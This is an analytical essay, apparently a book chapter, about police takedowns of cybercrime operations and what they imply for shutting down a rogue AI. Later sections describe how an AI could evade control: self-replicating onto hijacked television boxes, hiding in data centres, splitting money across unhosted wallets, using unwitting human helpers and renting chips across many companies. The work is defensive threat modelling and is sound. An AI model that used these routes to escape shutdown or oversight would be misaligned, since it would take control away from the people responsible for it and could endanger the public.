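A takedown combines several measures. Infected machines often find their command server by its domain name, and a company keeps the record that links the name to the server. A court can order that company to point the name at a police computer instead. The infected machines then connect to that computer and stop receiving the criminals' commands. Police can also go to the data centre and seize the server or copy its contents, which often include messages and customer lists. Bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment, so investigators can follow the money until it reaches a business that has its customer's name on record. If the operator lives in a country that cooperates, police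 arrest him.

The police mostly go to the people who control the things the hacker rents, so little of this requires them to be better at hacking than he is.

### Silk Road, AlphaBay and Hansa

Silk Road, the first large dark market, opened in 2011. The FBI found its server in Iceland and copied it in July 2013. Meanwhile, an American tax investigator had connected the site to Ross Ulbricht, a 29-year-old in San Francisco, through an old forum post that contained his email address. Ulbricht encrypted his laptop, so closing it would have made the evidence unreadable, perhaps even to experts. On October 1, 2013, two agents staged a couple's quarrel behind him in a public library. When he turned to look, another agent took the laptop while it was open and he was still logged in as the site's administrator, so investigators did not have to break the encryption.

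A successor, Silk Road 2.0, opened about five weeks later. Police closed it in November 2014 during Operation Onymous, a crackdown on many dark markets.

By 2017 the largest market was AlphaBay, with more than 200,000 users by the US Justice Department's count. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, had let his personal email address appear in the site's early welcome messages. On July 5, Thai police drove a car into the gate of his house in Bangkok. He came out to see what had happened, and the police found his computer unlocked.

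The police had prepared for AlphaBay's customers to move to another market. Dutch police had been secretly running a rival, Hansa, since June 20, after German police arrested its two suspected administrators. Investigators had once lost track of Hansa's server, which had moved to Lithuania, but a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server's logs led them to it (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*). When AlphaBay disappeared, the number of people joining Hansa rose eightfold. The police had altered the site to record passwords and save messages before it encrypted them. They closed it after 27 days and gave Europol, the EU's police agency, about 10,000 delivery addresses of buyers outside the Netherlands.

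Criminals who lose one site normally move to another, and the Hansa operation exploited this habit. Like KataGo building its ring, the customers entered a losing position without anyone forcing them. Leading them there would have been much harder if they had known that police were running the market.

### Two botnets that kept each other alive

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank passwords and became a service that let other criminals into infected computers. The Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines in less than ten months. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspects. Infected computers then contacted police servers, which sent them an update that removed Emotet in April.

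The police took over Emotet's command system and also cleaned the victims' machines, which is about as complete as a technical takedown gets. But some of the people behind Emotet were still free, and in November 2021 researchers saw TrickBot, another botnet, installing Emotet again.

TrickBot had survived a takedown of its own. In October 2020 Microsoft sued its unknown operators in a federal court in Virginia, arguing among other things that they were misusing its copyrighted code. The court allowed Microsoft to have the command servers' addresses disabled. By October 18, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they originally identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of them.

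That was 94% of the servers, which wasn't enough. TrickBot also had a backup address in a naming system that no company controls, so a judge had no one to send an order to. If one working server is enough to rebuild from, the police face the weakest-link rule. If each of 128 servers had a 94% chance of going offline, independently of the rest, the chance of all of them going offline would be about 0.04%.

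### Damaging a gang's reputation

LockBit was a ransomware gang that worked like a franchise. It supplied the software and a website for publishing stolen files, while partners, called affiliates, broke into companies and shared the ransoms with it. This arrangement depended on affiliates trusting LockBit to pay them and keep their identities secret, and on victims trusting it to delete their stolen files once they paid.

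In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners seized LockBit's servers and attacked that trust. They took over the gang's website and used it to publish facts about LockBit, keeping the site's design and the countdown clocks the gang had used to threaten victims. Affiliates who logged in found a message from the police. The NCA also revealed that LockBit had kept the files of some victims who had paid. In May it named the gang's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

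LockBit had new servers running within five days of the seizure. But by May, according to the NCA, its active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain by 73%. The research firm Chainalysis later estimated that ransom payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. Payments to all gangs fell by about 35% that year, so rivals didn't simply take over LockBit's income. The police weren't responsible for all of that decline, because another leading gang, ALPHV, closed in March 2024 after apparently cheating an affiliate, and more victims were refusing to pay.

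The technical part of this operation did little lasting harm, and the persuasion seems to have done much more. Khoroshev is still free, and his gang released a new version of its software in 2025.

### Operation Endgame

European and American police have since tried to make takedowns routine. Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targets programs that other criminals use to get into computers. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* describes how two of them work together, with Amadey getting into a computer and StealC then taking the passwords. Microsoft linked the pair to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. Many gangs buy from the same few suppliers, so these programs are a critical vulnerability in the Marines' sense, like an army's fuel.

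| Date | Some of the targets | What the police reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, TrickBot | 4 arrests, over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, TrickBot | About 300 servers, 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Main VenomRAT suspect arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | Amadey, StealC, SocGholish | Over 300 servers, over €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
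| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

Police made the 2024 arrests in Ukraine and Armenia, according to Fortune (2024). The next round partly targeted successor groups that had emerged after that year's takedowns, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. The programs listed in Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025) include TrickBot, nearly five years after Microsoft's lawsuit, and Qakbot, which the FBI had removed from hundreds of thousands of computers in 2023.

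StealC became a target again even sooner. *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (Witts, 2026) reported its disruption in June, and *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) listed it again in November. Either its operators had rebuilt within five months or the police had missed part of the network the first time. *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) says Europol announced no arrests in the November round.

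The police have increasingly gone after customers too. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how they used a captured database to trace people who had paid for access to infected machines. In November 2025 they contacted criminal users directly and asked for information, according to Piracy Monitor's *Operation Endgame*.

Some of the work helps victims even if the criminals return. Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* reports that police and their partners cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites in June 2026. The Dutch police counted another 681 in November (Politie, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*, 2026).

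But the table mostly measures what the police did. The number of servers they seized is weak evidence of how much crime followed. To know whether takedowns work, someone has to measure crime before and after them.

### What happened to the dark markets

In a 2017 study of Operation Onymous, the criminologists David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni followed sellers, sales and prices on the surviving markets. Many dealers retired soon after the police action, but its effects were limited and didn't last. Drug prices didn't rise, though a serious shortage should have raised them.

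In 2020, ElBahrawy and colleagues studied a longer period, using 133 million Bitcoin transactions on 31 dark markets. They found 24 unexpected closures, caused by police raids, fraud by the owners or other events. Each time, users moved quickly to other markets, usually to the one with the most trade. Those who moved were more active than those who didn't, so a closure mostly removes casual customers and gathers the more active ones on a larger site.

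Hansa may be an exception. Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh studied sellers who moved to Dream Market, the largest surviving market, after the 2017 operation. Hansa's sellers were more likely than those from other closed markets to start again under a new identity, since the police might have recorded the old one. A seller who changes names loses the customer ratings that persuade strangers to send money. The study covers only one operation and misses sellers who disguised themselves completely, but it supports the idea that the deception did more damage than an ordinary seizure would have.

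### Six weeks of fewer attacks

The most thorough measurements come from takedowns of booters, websites that attack other websites for a fee. For around $20 a month, a customer with no technical skill can flood a target with traffic, typically for five or ten minutes at a time. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games.

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On May 5, 2023, the FBI seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which it had already seized in December. Vu and colleagues had worked with the police beforehand, testing the sites and recording their activity every Monday. The police redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted, which let them see who was still trying to visit.

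After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of their domain name, such as from example.com to example.net. The other 23 never came back. After the May seizures, all 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours.

Traffic to the replacement sites was 80–90% lower than to the originals, but the effect on attacks was less impressive. The researchers measured attacks in four ways, two of which used decoy computers. Booters often send small requests to badly configured machines and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. Decoys imitate these machines and record the requests without passing anything on.

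| Source | Weekly attacks before December seizures | Weekly attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout, a security company (same type of attack) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million |

Vu and colleagues estimate an overall reduction of 20–40%, which lasted about six weeks at most. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect on any of the four measures.

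If attacks were 30% lower for six weeks, the police prevented a little under two weeks' worth of attacks, or 3% to 4% of a year's total. This may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four measures also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

An earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018, had a similar result. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic through a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction. One booter soon continued under a new domain.

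Displacement took different forms in the two operations. In 2018, a surviving booter took over much of the business of those that closed. In 2022, the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, escaped the seizures but grew no faster than before, and the recovery came from new, small sites. Removing the biggest supplier would therefore have worked better in 2018 than in 2022.

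The effects on people's attitudes lasted longer. The NCA had set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after about the first week, but forum users warned each other about them. Five years earlier, people on the same forum had mostly mocked the British police for their lack of skill. By 2023 more of them were talking about the risk of arrest, and fewer believed that booters were legal.

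Persuasion can also be cheap. From December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using one was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign was not a randomised experiment, so something else might explain part of the difference. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, but it apparently lasted about four times as long as the effect of seizing 48 booters.

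### Why criminals survive takedowns

Some operators live where the police can't reach them. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so naming Khoroshev embarrassed him and made him harder to do business with, but it didn't put him in prison. BornCity's *Operations Endgame, DanaBot-Net and Raptor disrupt infrastructure for ransomware attacks and more* mentions an American case against 16 members of a Russian gang. Such charges restrict where the accused can travel but may never lead to a trial.

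Criminals can also move their equipment out of reach. Of the booter domains that the FBI seized in December 2022, 88% were registered in the United States, compared with 69% of those it seized the following May. Booters also changed how they took payment, switching to cryptocurrency after PayPal closed accounts belonging to them in 2017 and sharply cut their income.

Booter operators also get faster with practice. For the nine booters that the FBI seized twice, the median time from buying a new domain to having the site running again was one hour. Nine sites are too few to measure a trend, but some operators keep spare domains to replace seized ones.

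Criminals can't so easily replace the trust of strangers or a person with rare skills. Silk Road's successor had to recruit its own sellers, and an affiliate who left LockBit had to decide whether the next gang was also an NCA operation. The longest-lasting damage in these cases mostly came from arrests and broken trust.

### Taking the target away

Defenders can also leave cyberspace by removing whatever the attacker wants to reach. In October 2026, thousands of organizations had to consider this at the same time, after researchers using AI found two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on around 70% of websites. According to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), the flaws could give an attacker full control of a server.

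PHP's developers had planned to publish a fix later in the month, but details leaked on October 20, so they released it the next day. Security agencies in several countries advised anyone who couldn't install it immediately to consider going offline. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026) reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took some of its systems offline as a precaution. Wikimedia marked the work as complete on its status page about ten and a half hours after the fix came out, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

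The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline, and the BBC limited access to some of its pages, according to *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026). Banks and airlines in Japan also suspended services.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan hadn't seen any of them succeed. One security researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day, so a site that spent those hours offline and came back with the fix might have avoided the most dangerous period.

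It's hard to say how much the withdrawal helped. Many sites that stayed online weren't hacked either. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives most of the credit to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws and to the researchers, who had quietly arranged for the largest hosting companies to get the fix early. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the whole response was an overreaction.

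Going offline also came too late to stop some attackers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) notes that Amazon had detected an attempt to use the flaws on October 17. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls (devices that guard the entrance to a network) and broken into a network connected to the US government. A defender can only withdraw equipment that it knows is exposed. *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (Alion, 2026) reports that Don Smith of the security company Sophos told the BBC that the hardest task was finding every place where PHP was running, since it can be hidden inside other products.

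Against an AI that keeps finding new flaws, the main problem would be how often defenders had to go offline. Ten and a half hours offline once a year is about 0.1% of the time. If a flaw this serious appeared every week, the same precaution would keep a site offline about 6% of the time. An encyclopedia could tolerate that, but a hospital's records system or an electricity grid might not. The PHP withdrawal also had an obvious end, because a fix already existed. Defenders who didn't know which flaw the AI was using wouldn't know when it was safe to return.

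### An opponent with no body to arrest

Most of the successes against cybercriminals relied on people whom the police could arrest, identify or frighten. An AI that runs without human operators has no body to arrest and may not fear prison or disgrace. It couldn't lose a laptop in a library, and it would have no old email address linking it to a childhood home, though it could make other mistakes.

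Nearly half of the booters seized in December never returned, and messages from some operators show they had decided the business was too risky. All those seized in May came back, probably because most of the easily discouraged operators had already left. An AI determined to take control would resemble the operators who stayed, so the police should not expect to frighten it into quitting.

An AI running its own botnet also wouldn't need strangers to trust it the way LockBit did. Booters have to advertise, and their customers took so few precautions that only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address. Copies of an AI could find each other without a public website or customer ratings. But if the AI hired criminals to do things it couldn't, the police could try to make them suspect they were working for a police operation.

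Police can seize domains and servers, redirect infected machines, and send those machines an update that removes the attacker's software, even if the attacker isn't human. The Emotet takedown shows that these methods can clear more than a million computers. Their effect ends when somebody rebuilds the network, which an AI might do much faster than people can.

Suppose an attacker needs a time $t$ to rebuild after each takedown, and the police then need a time $p$ to prepare the next one. The share of the time that the attacker spends out of action is

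$$\frac{t}{t+p}.$$

Emotet took ten months to return. If the police could prepare each new takedown in five months, roughly the gap between the two actions against StealC, an attacker as slow as Emotet would be out of action about two thirds of the time. An attacker that rebuilt in a day, as many of the booters did, would be out of action less than 1% of the time. To keep it out of action half the time, the police would have to prepare each takedown in a day too. TrickBot survived even though Microsoft came close to this speed, disabling 58 of its 59 replacement servers within days.

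## Do an AI's computers, money and helpers give defenders new targets?

An attacker that could rebuild its network within a day would outlast most takedowns. But an AI that wanted to govern a country would also need assets that are harder to replace, such as fast chips, electricity, money, people or robots to do physical work, and eventually territory. The table gives rough judgements of how exposed each asset would be.

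| Asset | Depends on | Who could cut it off | How fast | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a data centre | Power, cooling, repairs | The operator or a government | Hours, once somebody finds the AI | Other customers lose service |
| Hijacked household devices | Owners not noticing | Owners, makers, internet providers | Months, and never completely | Small for each household |
| Electricity | Power stations, lines, fuel | The power company | Minutes, or days if there are generators | Large if many people share the supply |
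| New chips | A few factories | Chip makers and governments | Years | Shortages if the ban is broad |
| Money | Keys, and businesses that accept it | Exchanges, banks, issuers, courts | Minutes to years | Usually small |
| Human helpers | Pay, secrecy, belief | Police, or the helpers themselves | Months to years | Usually small |
| Territory and robots | Nearly everything above | Armies | Months to years | Many deaths |

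### Copies that nobody can find

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI could run on cheap household electronics (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). They split a small language model across 15 television boxes. The model had 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory to hold the model alone, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Setting up the software for one more copy would take 71 to 150 hours.

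In a separate test, a larger model, GLM-5.2, tried to spread an AI program across eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). It installed a model with only eight billion parameters on the devices, rather than a copy of itself. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them all. Zhou and Freeman expected these models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

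Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The test is therefore poor evidence about how easily such a program would get into real devices. But criminals have already broken into real devices without AI. One botnet, Kimwolf, had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers, according to 华尔街见闻.

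In 2024 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. At the time nobody had shown a model completing the whole process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that several models had broken into deliberately vulnerable test machines and installed working copies of themselves or of another model, and that some of these copies had done the same.

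Over the same period, however, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues did the study, said that people were rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, replied that many of the test environments were like "soft jelly" compared with a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also said that copying a model would mean moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would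 probably attract attention on a monitored network.

These objections concern how hard it is for copies to spread. Once they have spread, the best-shot rule applies, because the AI needs only one copy to survive. If defenders have an independent 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each of 1,000 copies, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. Zhou and Freeman expected the number of copies to double within days. If it doubled every three days, a single survivor would become about 1,000 copies again in a month.

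### How much could the copies do?

A program spread over household devices would have very little computing power. If an AI took over two million devices like Kimwolf's and split each copy of itself across 15 of them, it would have about 133,000 copies. The researchers estimate that together these would do the work of about 40 H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for data centres. Some data centres have more than 100,000 of these chips. The AI would need about five billion devices to match a data centre of that size.

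The most capable models would be unsuited to running on people's television boxes. Nolan reports that some may have upwards of five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding a model of that size takes 63 H100s. Spread over television boxes in the same proportions as the test model, it would need nearly 2,900 of them, and data would have to pass through the whole chain to generate each word. An AI with superhuman skill at hacking would probably be a large model, so it would have to give up most of its ability if it fled to these boxes.

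To run a large model, an AI needs chips, electricity, cooling, network connections and somebody to replace broken parts. A shortage of one limits the use of the others, so this supply chain roughly follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose an AI has 100,000 chips, electricity for 60,000 and enough technicians to keep 20,000 working. It can use only 20,000, and more electricity wouldn't help. This reverses the roles in the one-breach games, because defenders can stop the AI by cutting off one input, unless it has a backup such as generators.

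An AI could therefore be very hard to erase but fairly easy to keep weak. Keeping it weak would stop it from governing a country, but might not prevent a catastrophe. Forty chips' worth of computing could be enough for an AI that only had to persuade one person to release a virus. Small models are also improving, so the same television boxes will be able to run something more capable next year.

An AI could avoid the shortage by hiding in a data centre that already has everything it needs. The podcast host Wiblin discusses a May 2026 METR report on the risk of such unauthorized deployments inside AI companies. An AI hidden there would have far more computing power than one on household devices, but all of it would be in buildings the company could switch off.

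### Electricity and chips

A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. The power company can disconnect it in minutes. Backup generators might keep it going for a day or two before they need another delivery of diesel.

How much a power cut harms other people depends on who shares the building and the power line with the AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), cites an estimate that a cluster of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, carried 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016. Cutting the power there to stop one AI would disrupt a large part of the world's communications. Hijacked household devices make the problem worse, because a power company can't cut off a television box without cutting off the family that owns it.

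New chips come from far fewer suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Within weeks, governments could stop an AI's known suppliers from selling to it, but it would keep the chips it already had. If 10% of them failed each year and it couldn't replace any, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. An embargo would therefore do more to stop the AI from growing than to shrink it. If the AI bought through companies that looked legitimate, governments might have to restrict sales to everyone.

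### Fifteen billion dollars in bitcoin

An AI with enough money could rent chips instead of hijacking devices. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 40 of them would cost about $700,000 a year and provide as much computing power as two million hijacked televisions. But the company that owned the chips would probably ask for proof of identity before renting them out, and it could later cut the AI off. The newsletter essay *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists identity checks among the main obstacles to an AI that tries to keep itself running.

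Cryptocurrency seems to suit an AI, since nobody needs a face or a passport to own it. On October 14, 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it was seeking forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, worth roughly $15 billion. This was the largest forfeiture action in the department's history, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice seizes about 15 billion in bitcoin* (2025). Prosecutors linked the money to Chen Zhi, founder of a Cambodian conglomerate, and to frauds in which criminals befriend people online and persuade them to make fake investments.

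Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin* reports that the coins were in "unhosted" wallets that Chen controlled. With an ordinary account, an exchange holds the secret keys needed to spend the coins, and a court can order it to hand them over. No company has the keys to an unhosted wallet, yet the government had the coins in its custody when it announced the action.

Prosecutors didn't say publicly how they got the keys. Analysts who study bitcoin's public records connected the coins to a mining business whose wallets somebody emptied in 2020, possibly because faulty software had produced keys that a computer could guess. If so, the case is weak evidence about an AI, which would be much less likely than a property tycoon to make that mistake. The case still shows how much an owner can lose at once by keeping a fortune in a few places. $15 billion would rent 100,000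 H100s for more than eight years at $2 an hour each.

An AI could divide its savings among thousands of cryptocurrency wallets with strong keys, and defenders might never get into most of them. Defenders would have a better chance when the AI spent the money. A power company or a landlord usually takes dollars, so the AI would have to go through an exchange or a bank. It could use stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary currency. But issuers such as Tether can freeze the tokens at a given address without the owner's keys. Once somebody has identified the address, the issuer can freeze them within minutes of deciding to, with little harm to anyone else.

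### People who do the physical work

North Korea has had a problem much like that of an AI without a body. Its programmers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, which then send a laptop to the new employee's home, so somebody in the United States has to receive it. From 2020 to 2023 Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, kept such laptops in her house and switched them on so that workers abroad could appear to be in the country. The scheme involved 309 companies and earned more than $17 million. When the FBI searched her house in October 2023, it found more than 90 laptops. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

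A search of one house ended the physical side of a large online operation and did little harm to anybody else. But investigators took three years to reach that point, and North Korea had other helpers. An AI could also hire many people for small tasks, so losing one of them wouldn't matter much.

Human helpers, unlike chips, can change sides. People who discovered that they were helping an AI take control would have a strong reason to go to the police, particularly if the police offered them immunity. The AI's safest helpers would be people who didn't know they were helping it. A technician replacing a broken part in a data centre has no reason to ask which program runs on it, and the 309 companies in the Chapman case thought they were paying ordinary employees. Defenders would have to find these people and convince them that they were helping an AI, and the AI might be more persuasive than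 the defenders.

An AI that replaced its human helpers with robots would depend less on loyalty, since robots don't inform on anyone, but more on factories for batteries and spare parts. It would also need people to repair the robots while they remain clumsy. The robots' manufacturer may be able to disable them with a software update.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for attacking such assets is about governments rather than an escaped AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what happens if one country races to build an AI far better than people at nearly everything. The country's rivals are in danger if it loses control of the AI, and it may be able to dominate them if it doesn't. They therefore have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

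Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would escalate in steps, beginning with spying. It might then secretly sabotage the AI's training, for example by corrupting its data. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Bombing the data centre would come later, although the researchers think this would probably be unnecessary, and threats against things unrelated to AI would come last.

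They argue that no country could protect a project like this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and nearly impossible to enlarge, and spies and hackers could still get in. They want governments to build data centres far from cities, agree on which actions would justify which responses, and allow inspections, to keep the threat from starting a wider war.

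Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in 2025 that rivals would find it hard to see how far an AI project had got, or to agree on what progress should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is much easier to recognize. Mutual assured destruction also relies on the threat of retaliation, while this scheme requires a government to attack first, perhaps over something the other side regards as ordinary research. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that inspections would reduce the uncertainty and that secret sabotage is less provocative than a missile, although sabotage can't deter anyone if nobody notices it.

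*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient and better able to counter military uses of AI, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

The proposal is most useful to human defenders for its account of how exposed a large data centre is. If an AI depends on one, several kinds of attack could stop it. But a missile that destroys the chips doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, so these attacks work best before the AI has escaped the data centre. A government can switch off a data centre on its own territory fairly safely, but bombing one in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that killed more people than the AI would have.

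### RAND's emergency options

Vermeer's study for RAND considers three drastic measures the United States might take, alone and at short notice, if the AI had already spread around the world.

Defenders could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the walls of a windowless metal building would weaken the field tenfold, so the pulse might wreck the power grid but leave many of the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers would also have good reason to think they were under attack.

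Shutting down the internet would be less violent but not much more reliable. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its main servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, most of them in other countries. Any shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI intact, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

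The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs, and another would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising than the alternatives, but speculative. Restrictions that kept such a program under human control might also make it too weak to win. But the defenders' software would have a great advantage in computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the AI had to collect power from scattered devices. If the AI had the equivalent of 40 chips and the defenders' software had 100,000, the difference could make up for a good deal of clumsiness in the software.

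Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. This is discouraging, but Vermeer considers the hardest version of the problem. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which removes the main weakness of a lopsided AI, and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer says would probably be better when the defenders know where the target is.

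Defenders may not know who is behind an attack. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, working out who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. Officials who blamed the wrong country might bomb a data centre that had nothing to do with the attack.

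### Insurgents who held ground

Two recent armed movements that began in hiding became easier to defeat once they governed territory, as we would expect if growth gives an attacker more to lose.

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka from the 1980s. At their strongest they had their own courts, police, bank and navy. These made them much more powerful than an ordinary guerrilla group, but they had to defend fixed positions and bring in weapons by sea. In 2006 and 2007 the Sri Lankan navy sank the ships they used as floating warehouses. The army, which had grown much larger, captured their administrative capital in January 2009 and destroyed their remaining forces by May.

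Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014 and at its peak ruled perhaps ten million people in Iraq and Syria. It taxed them and sold oil, which gave its enemies oil wells, refineries and stores of cash to bomb. It lost Mosul in 2017 and its last village in 2019, but its members went back to ambushes and bombings, and affiliates kept fighting in several other countries. Its enemies had destroyed its state but not the movement, and defenders might achieve roughly the same against an AI with many hidden copies.

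The Chinese Communists show that a group can survive being exposed to attack. They held a large base in southern China until 1934, when the Nationalist army surrounded it with lines of small forts. About 86,000 people broke out, and fewer than 10,000 reached the north-west a year later. Then Japan invaded. While the Nationalists did most of the early fighting, the Communists expanded in the countryside behind the Japanese lines, and by 1945 they governed around 90 million people. When the Nationalists attacked Yan'an, the Communist capital, in 1947, the Communists abandoned it to save their army, and two years later they had won the civil war.

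Three hand-picked cases can't establish how often growth leads to defeat, but they suggest that a growing movement's survival depends partly on whether its enemies are free to attack. The Tigers controlled territory for nearly 20 years before the government was strong enough to take it back. The Communists benefited from the Nationalists' war with Japan, and later got Soviet help in Manchuria. An AI might get a similar chance if governments were fighting each other, or if one of them sheltered the AI's data centres in return for its services.

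The Communists could also leave Yan'an with most of their strength. An AI that abandoned a data centre could take its knowledge as copies, but it would lose the chips. It would survive the retreat more easily than an army would, but have more trouble fighting afterwards.

### Targets that the defenders need too

An AI that understood all this could try to make its assets harder to attack by spreading them out. Spreading them too thinly would reduce its ability, as with the 133,000 copies that had the power of 40 chips. If it instead rented a few hundred chips in each of many ordinary data centres, it would keep much more of its ability, and defenders would have to find and persuade many different companies.

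The AI could also use assets whose owners don't know what they are for. A company might believe it was renting computers to a successful software business, and a court would rightly want evidence before ordering the company to stop. This protection lasts only as long as the AI behaves like a good customer. If it used the computers in an open attempt to seize power, many of the owners would have a reason to investigate.

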